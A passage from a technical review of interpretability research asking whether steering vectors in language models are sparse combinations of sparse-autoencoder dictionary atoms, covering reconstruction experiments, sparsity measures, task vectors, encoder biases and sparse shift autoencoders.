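The functional claim needs a separate experiment that adds v, the rebuilt vector Dc and the leftover v − Dc to the same activations on the same prompts. Their strengths have to be matched first, because a least-squares reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 to v is only 0.9 times as long as v. If v and Dc are added unscaled, a difference in their effects could come from length rather than direction. One remedy is to scale the vectors to the same length and compare them at several strengths. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead matches interventions by how far they shift the network's output distribution, and evaluates reconstruction quality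 separately.

*Line of Sight* varies the strength of the edit and plots how far the answers move towards the target concept against how coherent they remain, so a weak edit doesn't look better merely because it disturbs the text less. Reproducing v also means reproducing its side effects. If v makes text both French and formal while Dc only makes it French, Dc may be the more useful editing vector, but the code has lost part of what v does.

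If the leftover, v − Dc, strengthens the concept when added alone, some of the effect of v lies outside the chosen atoms, however small the geometric error. But any long enough vector changes the output, so the leftover needs to be compared with another vector of the same length, and the result can depend on which vector is chosen. Earlier work found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its next-word predictions much more than moving them the same distance in a uniformly random direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between random activations whose covariance matched that of real ones, and found that these were generally about as disruptive as SAE errors, although this varied by layer.

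They also rejected an earlier control that moved each activation towards a random one, because that direction subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. Random targets are also unrepresentative of real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations move towards a target in small steps. The output changes fastest at around step 41 if the target is a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, but at around step 52 if the target is random.

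The functional test should also include the coordinate axes. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that vectors for refusal kept most of their effect after most of their coordinates were set to zero, and that even deleting a moderate share at random did little damage. Deleting half of a vector's coordinates at random generally leaves a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. If an edit still works at that cosine, a reconstruction with the same cosine will probably work too, whichever atoms it uses.

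Choosing atoms by their effect on the output risks overfitting, because some of the 16,384 atoms will raise the score on a small set of prompts by luck. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* chooses atoms using the decoder directions and some training statistics, but not the rewards or outcomes of the runs that evaluate them. A test of editing vectors can also avoid using evaluation results by choosing atoms by geometric error alone, or by their effect on separate prompts.

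Matching outputs alone would not establish the mechanistic claim. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained to preserve the network's output instead of the activation. They gave output distributions similar to those from ordinary SAEs, but the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals, so the network may have computed its output differently. Comparing later activations after adding v with those after adding Dc would show whether this also happens with editing vectors.

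### An early attempt to measure sparsity

Deng and colleagues tried to test sparsity itself, using activations rather than editing vectors. Previous work had mostly judged sparse coding by whether people could interpret the atoms, which gives little information about whether the data are sparse. Deng and colleagues learned a dictionary and non-negative codes by minimising the same kind of loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty, and computed four measures from the result:

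- the non-zero count, N₀ = average of ‖c‖₀
- the final loss, L = average of (‖x − Dc‖₂² + λ‖c‖₁)
- the average coefficient norm, S₁ = (average of ‖c‖₁) / (average of ‖c‖∞), where ‖c‖∞ is the largest coefficient in a code
- the normalised loss, L_norm = L / (λ × average of ‖c‖∞)

If every code has four coefficients equal to 1, then S₁ is 4. With λ = 0.1 and a squared error of 0.05, the normalised loss is (0.05 + 0.4)/0.1, or 4.5. This loss is S₁ plus the squared error divided by λ, so a high value can mean either many active features or a poor fit.

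Deng and colleagues checked the measures on synthetic data with known sparsity. They drew 1,024 random features in 256 dimensions, activated an average of *a* of them in each vector with strengths between 0 and 1, and added a little noise. The average strength is one half, so they took *a*/2 as the correct value. The normalised loss, like S₁, tracked this value well up to about 20 and then levelled off, so a reading near 20 could come from data with many more active features.

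The non-zero count was too high, probably because the solver keeps adding atoms until no remaining inner product exceeds λ/2, and small errors in the dictionary leave a remainder large enough to pass this threshold. Suppose the data contain one feature at strength 1 and the learned atom has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The remainder then has a length of 0.31. Among the dictionary's 2,048 atoms, the one that fits this remainder best by chance has an inner product of about 0.06 with it. With λ at about a tenth of the largest coefficient, the threshold is 0.05, so a second atom enters the code. It adds one to N₀ but only about 0.01 to S₁.

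They also ran the measures on three kinds of control data that are not sparse combinations of features. The first was a standard Gaussian, which has no preferred direction. The second also had no preferred direction, but its vectors varied widely in length. In the third, every coordinate was randomly +1 or −1. S₁ and the normalised loss separated all three from sparse data. The non-zero count did not separate the data with unequal lengths, and the final loss did not separate the Gaussian. These results held when the researchers doubled the dictionary size or the noise. In 64 dimensions, however, the measures poorly distinguished data with 20 active features from the controls, presumably because 20 is not small compared with 64.

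Deng and colleagues then tested token embeddings, the vectors that represent a language model's input tokens before the first layer. The embeddings came from four small versions of BERT, three TinyStories models, and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. In all of them, the normalised loss was far below that of a standard Gaussian, and the codes explained over 90% of the variance. The measured number of active features rose with the dimension, but more slowly. The three strongest atoms for the GPT-2 token "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time. Copying cannot explain the result for GPT-2, which has about eight tokens for every atom in a dictionary of this size.

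For the BERT models they also measured the later layers, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and codes that explained at least 98% of the variance. Every layer came out sparse. The embeddings were the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. This pattern is less certain than the overall result, because they used a single λ for all the layers of each model, and a fixed λ distorts comparisons between activations of different lengths.

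A more serious gap is that all three artificial controls have equal variance in every direction, and the embeddings do not. A Gaussian with most of its variance in a few directions would also score lower than a standard one. The results therefore show that embeddings and activations differ from evenly spread noise, but some of the difference may come from their covariance. Testing a Gaussian with matching covariance would show how much. The experiments used small models and no editing vectors, so they support one premise of the sparse expansion hypothesis but don't test the hypothesis itself.

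Later work suggests that a good sparse fit may not identify the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and L0. With realistic, very unequal feature frequencies, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. This is less surprising given the chance calculation, by which the 20 best-fitting atoms of a random dictionary would already explain about 70% of a random vector, because there are so many atoms in so few dimensions.

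## Editing vectors expanded over existing dictionaries

Since 2024, researchers have used the dictionaries of SAEs trained on ordinary text to study editing vectors. Some try to rebuild an existing editing vector from a few atoms. Others look for any small set of atoms that changes the behaviour, whether or not their sum resembles the original vector. Finding such a set shows that a sparse editing vector exists for the concept, but the difference of means for the same concept may still take hundreds of atoms to rebuild.

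### Anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL

In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, part of DeepMind's 2024 research notes, Conmy and Nanda worked with two editing vectors that earlier researchers had made for GPT-2 XL. Their SAE had 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60, though more than half of the latents never activated.

The anger vector is the layer-20 activations for "Anger" minus those for "Calm". Adding it to the prompt "I think you're" makes the model continue with insults. Conmy and Nanda ran the SAE on "Anger" alone, rather than expanding this difference, and found that the most active latent on its last token responded to anger and accounted for 16% of the code's L1 norm. They then added this one atom instead of the whole vector. For each edit, they counted the continuations that contained words from a list of angry vocabulary and measured how much the edit worsened the model's predictions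 of ordinary text. Over a range of strengths, the single atom produced more angry continuations than the whole vector when both worsened predictions by the same amount.

The word count is crude, since it included "idiot" but missed a continuation that called the reader a fool. The angriest continuations also required setting the atom to just over 30 times its strength on the prompt. Even so, one atom worked better than the vector it came from.

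This does not make the anger vector sparse. Suppose an editing vector contains one unit of a concept atom and 0.2 units of each of a hundred unrelated atoms, all perpendicular to one another. The concept atom has a cosine of only 0.45 with the vector, and approximating the vector with even the best 20 atoms leaves an error of 80%. Yet the concept atom alone would have the full effect on the concept, without the side effects of the other hundred.

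The wedding vector was harder to improve. It is the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those for "I do not talk about weddings constantly", taken position by position. Conmy and Nanda encoded both sentences and listed the latents that were more active on the first. Most were easy to interpret. Two responded to the word "weddings", and others to plurals, to "constantly", to words ending in "-ly", and to the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length. But when they kept only the interpretable latents from the first sentence, the vector produced notably fewer wedding-related continuations than the original for the same damage.

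The SAE had kept the relevant information. When Conmy and Nanda used both codes in full and subtracted one reconstruction from the other, the result was somewhat worse than the original vector at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. The hand-picked version lacked latents from the second sentence. They started with the ten strongest latents at each position in the first sentence, and subtracting three to five of the second sentence's strongest latents improved the vector drastically. The subtracted latents seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped so much. The atoms that look relevant to a concept are therefore not always the ones that produce the effect, and some of the important coefficients are negative.

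They also tried removing atoms from the original vector instead of rebuilding it. Removing two atoms that responded to spaces improved the vector and eliminated stray double spaces in the output. Since the rest of the vector stayed the same, this result does not depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the vector.

### Task vectors

Some editing vectors, called task vectors, make a model carry out a task without instructions or examples. To compute a task vector, researchers give the model a list of solved examples, such as words, each followed by an arrow and its antonym, and average the activations at the arrows. Adding this average at the arrow of a new prompt without examples makes the model give the antonym. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, tried three ways of expressing task vectors over an SAE's atoms. They scored each version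 by the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

The SAE's own encoder produced codes with about 100 active latents. For Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), the reconstructions worked much worse than the original task vectors, and the reconstruction of the English-to-Spanish translation vector lost nearly all of its effect. Gradient pursuit with a target of 40 atoms did not solve the problem. In some examples, roughly the first 30 atoms it chose belonged to dense latents, which are active on a large share of all inputs and carry little information about the task.

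The preference for dense latents probably comes from how task vectors are computed. A task vector is an average, not a difference, so it still contains whatever all activations have in common. If this shared part makes up most of the vector's length, a method that minimises geometric error has to reconstruct it first. The part that specifies the task may be much sparser. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a single task-related atom recovered some of the task vector's effect and almost matched the encoder's full reconstruction.

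Their third method started from the encoder's code and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent to make the correct answers more likely, rather than to reconstruct the vector. An L1 penalty removed unnecessary latents. This reduced the codes from about 100 latents to between 8 and 15, and the new vectors worked better than the originals. On Gemma 1 2B, a small model from Google, codes with 5 to 15 latents matched or beat the original vectors on most tasks. The new vectors sometimes generalised better too. One made for translating single words gave a loss of 14.7 on whole sentences, compared with 18.1 for the original (lower is better).

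Kharlapenko and colleagues say the method has low faithfulness to the original task vector, because nothing in the training keeps the new vector close to it. The results therefore show that vectors made of 5 to 15 atoms can induce these tasks, but they do not give a value of k for the task vectors themselves. Many of the surviving atoms related to the task, but the full set cannot be read as a list of the task's parts, because some dense latents also survived, and removing those made the vectors considerably worse.

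It is also unclear how much the SAE's dictionary contributed. The method failed when it started from random coefficients, so the encoder's code must contain useful information about the task. But training can find effective combinations of many kinds of directions. Running the same procedure over a dictionary of random atoms would give a baseline.

### What an encoder does to an editing vector

Because the reconstructions were poor, Mayne and colleagues compared the corrigibility vector's code with the zero vector's. The table lists every latent that was among the five most active for either vector. If a latent was in only one vector's top five, its value for the other vector is an upper limit.

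| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | at most 10.7 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 15471 | at most 11.4 | 11.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Four of the top five latents are the same, and latents 4888 and 15603 came first and second for all seven behaviours in the study. These latents reflect the encoder's biases, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as components of corrigibility. The codes are not quite identical, though. Latent 12695 is at least 12 higher for the corrigibility vector, twice the change in latent 4888. The encoder does respond to the vector, but ranking latents by activation hides the response because the biases largely determine the ranking.

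Rescaling the vector does not restore the shared components that the biases offset. The corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 to the activation of latent 4888. Multiplying the vector by ten would raise this contribution to about 60 and the activation to about 149, even further from the latent's usual value near zero. A very large multiple would make the biases negligible, but it would also make the thresholds that keep most latents inactive negligible. Only the sign of each inner product would then matter, so about half of the 16,384 latents would be active.

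This problem probably does not account for all the trouble with task vectors. As averages, they keep the components that the biases offset.

The encoder also cannot return negative coefficients. Among the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, which show the opposite of corrigibility. They conclude that a substantial part of the vector works by subtracting atoms. The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be close to 50% even if only a few latents were related to corrigibility and the rest differed between the two sets by chance. Their count of how many of the 100 largest differences are negative is less open to this objection.

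The pair of atoms with a cosine of −0.82 illustrates this better than either count. One of their latents, 14004, was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the editing vector should have a negative coefficient for it. The encoder instead gave it a coefficient of zero and activated the other latent, 3517, which was rarely active on prompts of either kind. A reader of the code would conclude that the vector adds the concept of 3517, although it is more natural to say that it removes the concept of 14004.

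Mayne and colleagues suggest that both descriptions may be correct, depending on which activation the vector is added to. Adding the vector weakens latent 14004 if that latent is already active, but may activate latent 3517 if it is not. A code that is valid for every prompt could then be impossible to interpret, even though both descriptions use the same number of atoms.

These findings show that the encoder is an unreliable measuring tool, but not that the vectors lack a sparse expansion with positive and negative coefficients. Mayne and colleagues did not fit such an expansion directly. To avoid the encoder's faults, they proposed encoding the positive and negative prompts separately and subtracting the codes. The encoder then receives only real activations, and the difference can have negative coefficients.

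### Editing vectors built from latents

Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, use this approach on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They encode each prompt and keep the latents that are active on at least a fraction τ of either the positive or the negative prompts. They drop latents that pass the threshold for both sets, treating them as unrelated to the behaviour. Each remaining latent's coefficient is its average activation where it is active, negated if the latent comes from the negative prompts.

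The result differs from an expansion of the difference of means. With τ = 0.7, a latent that is active on 71% of the positive prompts and 69% of the negative ones enters at full strength, although it hardly distinguishes the two sets. A latent that is active on every prompt, but twice as strongly on the positive ones, is removed. Keeping the shared latents made little difference in practice, because their average activations nearly cancel.

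Bayat and colleagues also apply the vector differently. They encode the current activation, add the vector to its code, apply the SAE's non-linearity again and decode, then add back the part of the original activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. If a latent has an activation of 2 and the vector's coefficient for it is −5, the edit can only subtract 2. The vector effectively added to the activation therefore varies with the activation, whereas the sparse expansion hypothesis concerns fixed vectors.

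The method can change behaviour considerably. In one test, the 2-billion-parameter model chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The vector for short-sighted choices raised the probability of taking the immediate reward from 36% to 70%, and the reversed vector lowered it to 14%. Vectors that kept only the positive or only the negative coefficients of the code worked less well, so both signs contributed.

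Two vectors over the same dictionary could also act together. In this test, each option included either Alice or Bob. The short-sightedness vector alone raised the probability of an immediate reward with Bob by 11 points. When Bayat and colleagues also added two atoms for male characters and subtracted three for female ones, the probability rose by 24 points. Vectors should combine this way if concepts share a dictionary, but a single successful example is limited evidence.

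The number of atoms in the vector for a behaviour depended on the dictionary and the threshold. As the SAEs grew from about 16,000 latents to a million, the vectors contained fewer latents, particularly at τ = 0.9, while the number of latents active on the prompts stayed about the same. Performance held up when the vectors strengthened a behaviour and declined slightly when they weakened it. A stricter threshold made the vectors sparser but generally reduced their effect, and the strictest, τ = 1, worked worst.

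Zhao and colleagues use latents to improve the difference of means itself. They rank the latents by how well they separate the two sets, multiply the activations of the top k by a factor s between 10 and 100, and rebuild the activations. They leave the other latents unchanged and add back the SAE's reconstruction error. The new difference of means is therefore

v′ = v + (s − 1) × (the top k latents' share of the difference)

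where that share is the sum of the k atoms, each multiplied by the difference between its latent's two average activations. The original vector v is still there in full, so v′ is no sparser than v, although a large s can make the second term dominate.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate over six concepts rose from 19% to 26%. The success rate is the share of outputs that show the concept with steering minus the share that do so without it. The largest gain was for political speech, from 20% to 36%, and the smallest was for corrigibility, from 28% to 30%. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so the gain for corrigibility is a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues also searched over 35 combinations of k and s, as well as the strength of the edit. Such a search can produce gains of this size by luck if the same prompts are used to choose the best setting and to measure the gain. Some settings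 amplified as many as 50,000 of the SAE's 131,072 latents, and an improvement at such a k would not be evidence for or against sparsity.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They build vectors entirely from selected latents, using four published ways of ranking them, and compare the results with the ordinary difference of means. On Gemma 2 2B, all four rankings beat the difference of means by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points at changing sentiment and reducing toxicity, but did slightly worse on a third task, which concerns conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt. On Llama 2 7B, all four beat the difference of means on every task. Their margin for sentiment ranged from 0.2 to 21 points depending on the ranking, so the choice of latents mattered more than whether the vector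 was built from latents.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of latents from 100 to 1,500. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. The smallest vectors have 100 latents in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, which is fairly sparse, but the experiment doesn't show whether 10 would have been enough.

The best atoms are hard to identify. Liu and colleagues kept the 50 highest-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from the next hundred, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to SAEs splitting one concept among several similar atoms, some of which rank low despite being just as effective. When they replaced some of the selected latents with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones, most results improved, usually by one or two points. Similar atoms can also contribute to an edit without being selected,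 because adding one atom changes an activation's inner products with all the others. In tests on one behaviour, *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that atoms with close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients.

### Vectors with a single atom

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) tested the sparsest case, k = 1. For each task, Xie looked for latents that were among the most active at the end of a prompt with an instruction or solved examples, but not at the end of the same prompt without them. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs when the prompt contained no instruction or examples. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of math word problems. The formatting tests used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

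| Task | Difference of means | One atom |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| Lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B | 56.0 | 70.8 |

The mathematical results should be read with some caution. On GSM8K, adding the word "Since" to the end of the prompt gave the smaller model a score of 18.4%, almost the same as the atom that helped it. On SVAMP, the difference of means was a weak comparison, because the larger model scored 64.7% without any editing.

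In the formatting tests, the labels that others had given the latents were a poor guide. The best latent for upper case was labelled as relating to rules in user agreements, and the labels of the two that worked for lower case had no obvious connection with it. Three latents had labels that mentioned JSON, but steering with each separately gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. Xie did not try combining them, so the gap to 97.6% shows only that none of the three is enough by itself.

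Single atoms failed completely when the task was to include a particular word in the response. The most active latents were nearly the same with and without the instruction. The failure may be due more to the concept than to the dictionary. If every prompt asks for a different word, there is no single direction for "include this word", and averaging over prompts largely removes the latents for individual words.

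Results like those for upper case support the claim that some concepts have very sparse editing vectors. They also make it less likely that the differences of means for those concepts are equally sparse. If one atom works better than the whole difference, some of the rest of the difference must be useless or harmful. The rest could be a few unwanted atoms, like the ones for spaces in the wedding vector, or small amounts of a great many atoms. Only expanding the difference of means can distinguish the two.

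### AxBench

The best-known evidence against steering with SAEs is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. *AxBench* generates text that shows a concept by prompting a language model to answer an instruction and include the concept, even if the answer is then not fully coherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled data to select latents and decide which concept each one represents. SAEs then performed nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. This suggests that much of the original deficit came from using the wrong atoms, not from a lack of suitable ones in the dictionary. Supervised search has an advantage over methods that rely on existing labels for the latents, so the result is better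 evidence that effective atoms exist than that SAEs are a convenient tool.

Even the original result would not have refuted the sparse expansion hypothesis. If a concept's editing vector needs five atoms, a method that uses only one may lose to the difference of means even though the vector is very sparse. A benchmark that scores outputs also cannot measure how many atoms are needed to rebuild the winning vector.

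Jørgensen and Hansen also report evidence that steering may not require an SAE with a low L0, contrary to earlier findings. Bayat and colleagues likewise got stronger effects from SAEs with a higher L0. In both cases, L0 is the number of latents active on an ordinary activation, not of atoms in the editing vector.

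## Dictionaries learned from differences between activations

The SAEs in the previous section learned their dictionaries from individual activations, but an editing vector is a difference between activations. Researchers can instead learn the dictionary from such differences. Subtraction removes whatever all activations share, so the encoder needs no biases to offset it. Under suitable assumptions, one can also prove that the learned atoms are the true concept directions. However, the atoms and the editing vector may come from the same data, so a good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it would be with a dictionary fixed in advance.

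### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Joshi and colleagues designed the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) for pairs of texts that differ in several concepts when nobody has recorded which ones. They use the last token's activation after the final layer and model it as a linear function of its concepts. Let S be the set of concepts that differ in a given pair, and V the set of concepts that differ in at least one pair. The difference between the two activations is then

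δ = A_V s

where the columns of A_V are the directions of the concepts in V, and s lists how much each of them changes.

One of their datasets consists of word pairs such as "brother" and "sister", which differ in gender, or "Widow" and "Veuf", which differ in gender and language. A third of the pairs differ only in gender, a third only in language and a third in both. V therefore contains two concepts, and the average number that change per pair is 4/3.

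In theory, the SSAE has one latent for each concept in V. Its encoder and decoder are both affine, meaning that each multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant:

ŝ = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e  and  δ̂ = W_d ŝ + b_d

The encoder has no ReLU or TopK, so coefficients can be negative. An ordinary SAE needs a non-linearity because it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Here the atoms are linearly independent, so a single matrix can recover s from δ exactly. Training minimises the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖₂² while keeping the average of ‖ŝ‖₀ at or below β.

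### Why the sparsest dictionary is the right one

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V contains at most d concepts.
3. The observed changes s span all the dimensions of V.
4. For every concept in V, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in each of the other concepts. Within each set S, the amounts of change also vary continuously.

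The fourth assumption excludes concepts that always change together. It allows correlated concepts, and even data in which all concepts but one change in every pair.

With only the first three assumptions, an SSAE that reconstructs every difference exactly can still have the wrong atoms. Its decoder must equal A_V L for some invertible matrix L, so each atom can mix all the concept directions. For the word pairs, the atoms "French" and "French plus female" reconstruct the differences as well as "French" and "female" do.

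The L0 constraint excludes such mixtures. The theorem sets the limit β to the average number of concepts that change. The true dictionary has zero error at this limit, so every optimal solution must also have zero error, and its codes have the form L⁻¹s. Each latent is therefore a weighted sum of the changes in one or more concepts. Because the amounts vary continuously, this sum is non-zero with probability 1 whenever any of those concepts changes.

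Since L⁻¹ is invertible, each latent can be assigned a different concept that it depends on. Each latent is then active at least as often as its concept changes. If the latent assigned to French also depended on gender, it would be active on the gender-only pairs too, and the average L0 norm would exceed β. The fourth assumption guarantees that such pairs exist for any two concepts. Each latent must therefore depend on exactly one concept, so the atoms are correct up to order and scale. In the example, the dictionary with "French plus female" uses an average of 5/3 atoms per pair, while the true one uses 4/3.

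This argument depends on exact zeros. If the differences contain even a little noise in every direction, an affine encoder almost never returns zero, so the average L0 norm is about the same for every dictionary. The theorem does not include a tolerance ε for such noise.

It also fails for concepts that are either on or off. Suppose that switching to French and switching to female each change the activation by a fixed amount. A single "French plus female" atom then accounts for the pairs that differ in both concepts, and the mixed dictionary also averages 4/3 atoms per pair. If more pairs differed in both, the mixed dictionary would have the lower average. Joshi and colleagues note that their assumption is violated when changes can take only finitely many values. Real activations probably vary more than this, because the shift from English to French depends somewhat on the word.

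### What the theorem leaves open for L1

Because L0 isn't differentiable, Joshi and colleagues train with a limit on the average L1 norm instead. As in ordinary SAE training, they keep every atom at length one. The proof does not extend to this version, because it relies on how often latents are active, whereas L1 also depends on how strongly they are active.

In a small example that satisfies all four assumptions, minimizing L1 gives the wrong dictionary. Suppose the French and female directions are perpendicular and have length one. Both concepts change in 80% of pairs, by nearly equal amounts that average 1, and each changes alone in 10%. An alternative dictionary replaces the female atom with a unit vector halfway between the two directions.

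| Dictionary | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| French and female | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| French and an equal mixture | 1.9 | about 1.5 |

With an L0 limit of 1.8, only the true dictionary can reconstruct every difference. With an L1 limit of 1.8, both the true dictionary and the mixture can. With an L1 limit of 1.5, only the mixture can.

L1 did work on Joshi and colleagues' synthetic data. They matched latents to concepts one to one and averaged the absolute correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The SSAE scored at least 0.993 with 3, 4 and 10 concepts, while the same model without a sparsity constraint scored between 0.77 and 0.87. These data presumably lacked concepts that nearly always changed together.

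Nobody knows the right limit β for real text. Joshi and colleagues chose it, along with the learning rate, by training from five random seeds and preferring settings for which the resulting codes agreed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* bases a definition on this kind of agreement, calling an SAE nearly identifiable if separate trainings on unlimited data must give the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign, to within fixed tolerances. But consistent training can still produce wrong atoms. In the example above, training could produce the same mixture from every seed.

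### Recovery of known concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, Pythia 70M. Four of their datasets contain only 100 to 200 word pairs each. The others cover truthful answers, sycophancy, refusal and biographies labelled by gender and profession. The table gives the recovery scores on Gemma. "Best SAE" is the highest score among four ordinary SAEs, one of which was pretrained on a large general text corpus. The linear probe is a classifier trained with the concept labels.

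| Dataset | SSAE | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Male to female | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first two rows and the truthfulness row hardly test the theorem, because only one concept varies in each dataset. With nothing to separate, an ordinary difference of means should find the direction. The two rows with two concepts each are more relevant. The SSAE's largest advantage was on French and German, but it nearly disappeared on Pythia, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and a pretrained SAE scored 0.70. On sycophancy, the Pythia SSAE did worse than all four SAEs. On the biographies, the SSAE's score on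 Gemma varied between runs by far more than its lead.

The dictionary size in these experiments also departs from the theory. The SSAEs had one latent per activation dimension (2,304 for Gemma), far more than the number of word pairs. Such a dictionary could store every training difference as its own atom. In a separate test, SSAEs with exactly one latent per concept scored 0.99 on the word pairs, while wider ones scored between 0.70 and 0.76. These lower scores are hard to reconcile with the main results, where wide SSAEs scored about 0.9.

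The wider SSAEs nevertheless gave better editing vectors. Joshi and colleagues compared single atoms with the true differences in held-out pairs that varied in one concept, and the cosine similarity rose as they added latents. They conclude that recovery scores and steering success can diverge. A dictionary can contain a good atom for French even if it typically encodes a difference by splitting French across several latents.

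The French atom, which Joshi and colleagues learned from names of occupations, also worked on household objects, where it predicted the translated words' activations better than atoms from ordinary SAEs did. They also steered generated text with the atom that correlated best with gender in the biographies. For a prompt about a physicist working late, all three unsteered continuations used male pronouns, and all three steered at a strength of 2 used female ones. But Joshi and colleagues added the atom after the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the scores of the next words. It could therefore work by favouring "she" and "her" without changing anything the network computes about the physicist.

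### Splitting one editing vector into sixteen atoms

Hiramatsu and colleagues address the narrower question of what parts make up one particular editing vector. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, doesn't need paired texts. They contrasted answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, and unsafe responses with safe ones. For each side of each contrast, they sampled 8,192 prompts with responses and recorded activations halfway and three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

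From each activation with the concept, they subtracted the most similar activation without it, by cosine similarity, in the same batch of 512. An activation contains information about both its token and the surrounding text, and subtracting a similar activation cancels much of what comes from the token. One activation without the concept can appear in several pairs, so the average of these differences is not exactly the ordinary difference of means.

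They then trained a BatchTopK SAE with 16 latents on the differences, with an average of four active at a time. Its decoder has no bias, because a bias would tend to learn the average difference, which is roughly the editing vector itself, and would not count towards L0. The atoms would then describe only deviations from that average.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested the geometric claim directly by rescaling the difference of means to the typical length of the training differences and running it through the SAE. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.94 to 0.97. If the coefficients were the best ones for the chosen atoms, a cosine of 0.96 would mean an error of 28% of the original's length. The codes used 9 to 14 atoms, in layers of 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

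Sixteen random atoms would reach a cosine of less than 0.07, so k = 14 with this error would be a strong result if the SAE had not learned its atoms from differences whose average is close to the vector it had to rebuild. A dictionary with a single atom along that average would have done at least as well with k = 1. The reconstruction also used more than half of the available atoms, so the result shows that the vector lies near a 16-dimensional space, but not that it is sparse within that space. Averaging increased the number of atoms from about four per difference to at least nine, as expected if different pairs contain different concepts. The error on the individual differences would be a more demanding measure, because there are far more differences than atoms.

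### Whether the parts are concepts

To interpret an atom, Hiramatsu and colleagues added it to the model's activations and asked a language model to describe how the answers changed. Other models, used as judges, then discarded atoms that were irrelevant to the dataset, had effects that didn't match their descriptions, or duplicated another atom. Of the 128 atoms in eight dictionaries, 36 remained. For the biomedical contrast, the remaining atoms at the later layer of Qwen concerned cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease.

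A judge named the most prominent concept that steering added on each of 128 new instructions, and the consistency score is the average cosine between embeddings of these names. The surviving atoms averaged between 0.29 and 0.55, and the differences of means scored between 0.14 and 0.50. The atoms did better in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the unsafe vector at Qwen's earlier layer, where the difference of means was already mostly about cyberattacks.

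Two controls weaken this result as evidence for sparsity. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to 16 randomly chosen training differences. Only 13 in total passed across the eight settings, but in five of the seven settings where any passed, they were also more consistent than the difference of means. Filtering therefore accounts for part of the improvement. The other control replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that capture most of the differences' squared length and doesn't use sparsity. It matched or beat the SAE's consistency in five settings.

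When Hiramatsu and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for the unsafe contrast in one layer from 16 to 128 latents, the number of surviving SAE atoms rose from 7 to 33, and the atoms became more specific and more consistent. The number of surviving singular vectors rose only from 7 to 11. Sparsity therefore seems to help find narrow concepts, but the number of parts depends on the chosen dictionary size. A second random seed produced similar themes with somewhat different atoms, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that the decomposition is unique.

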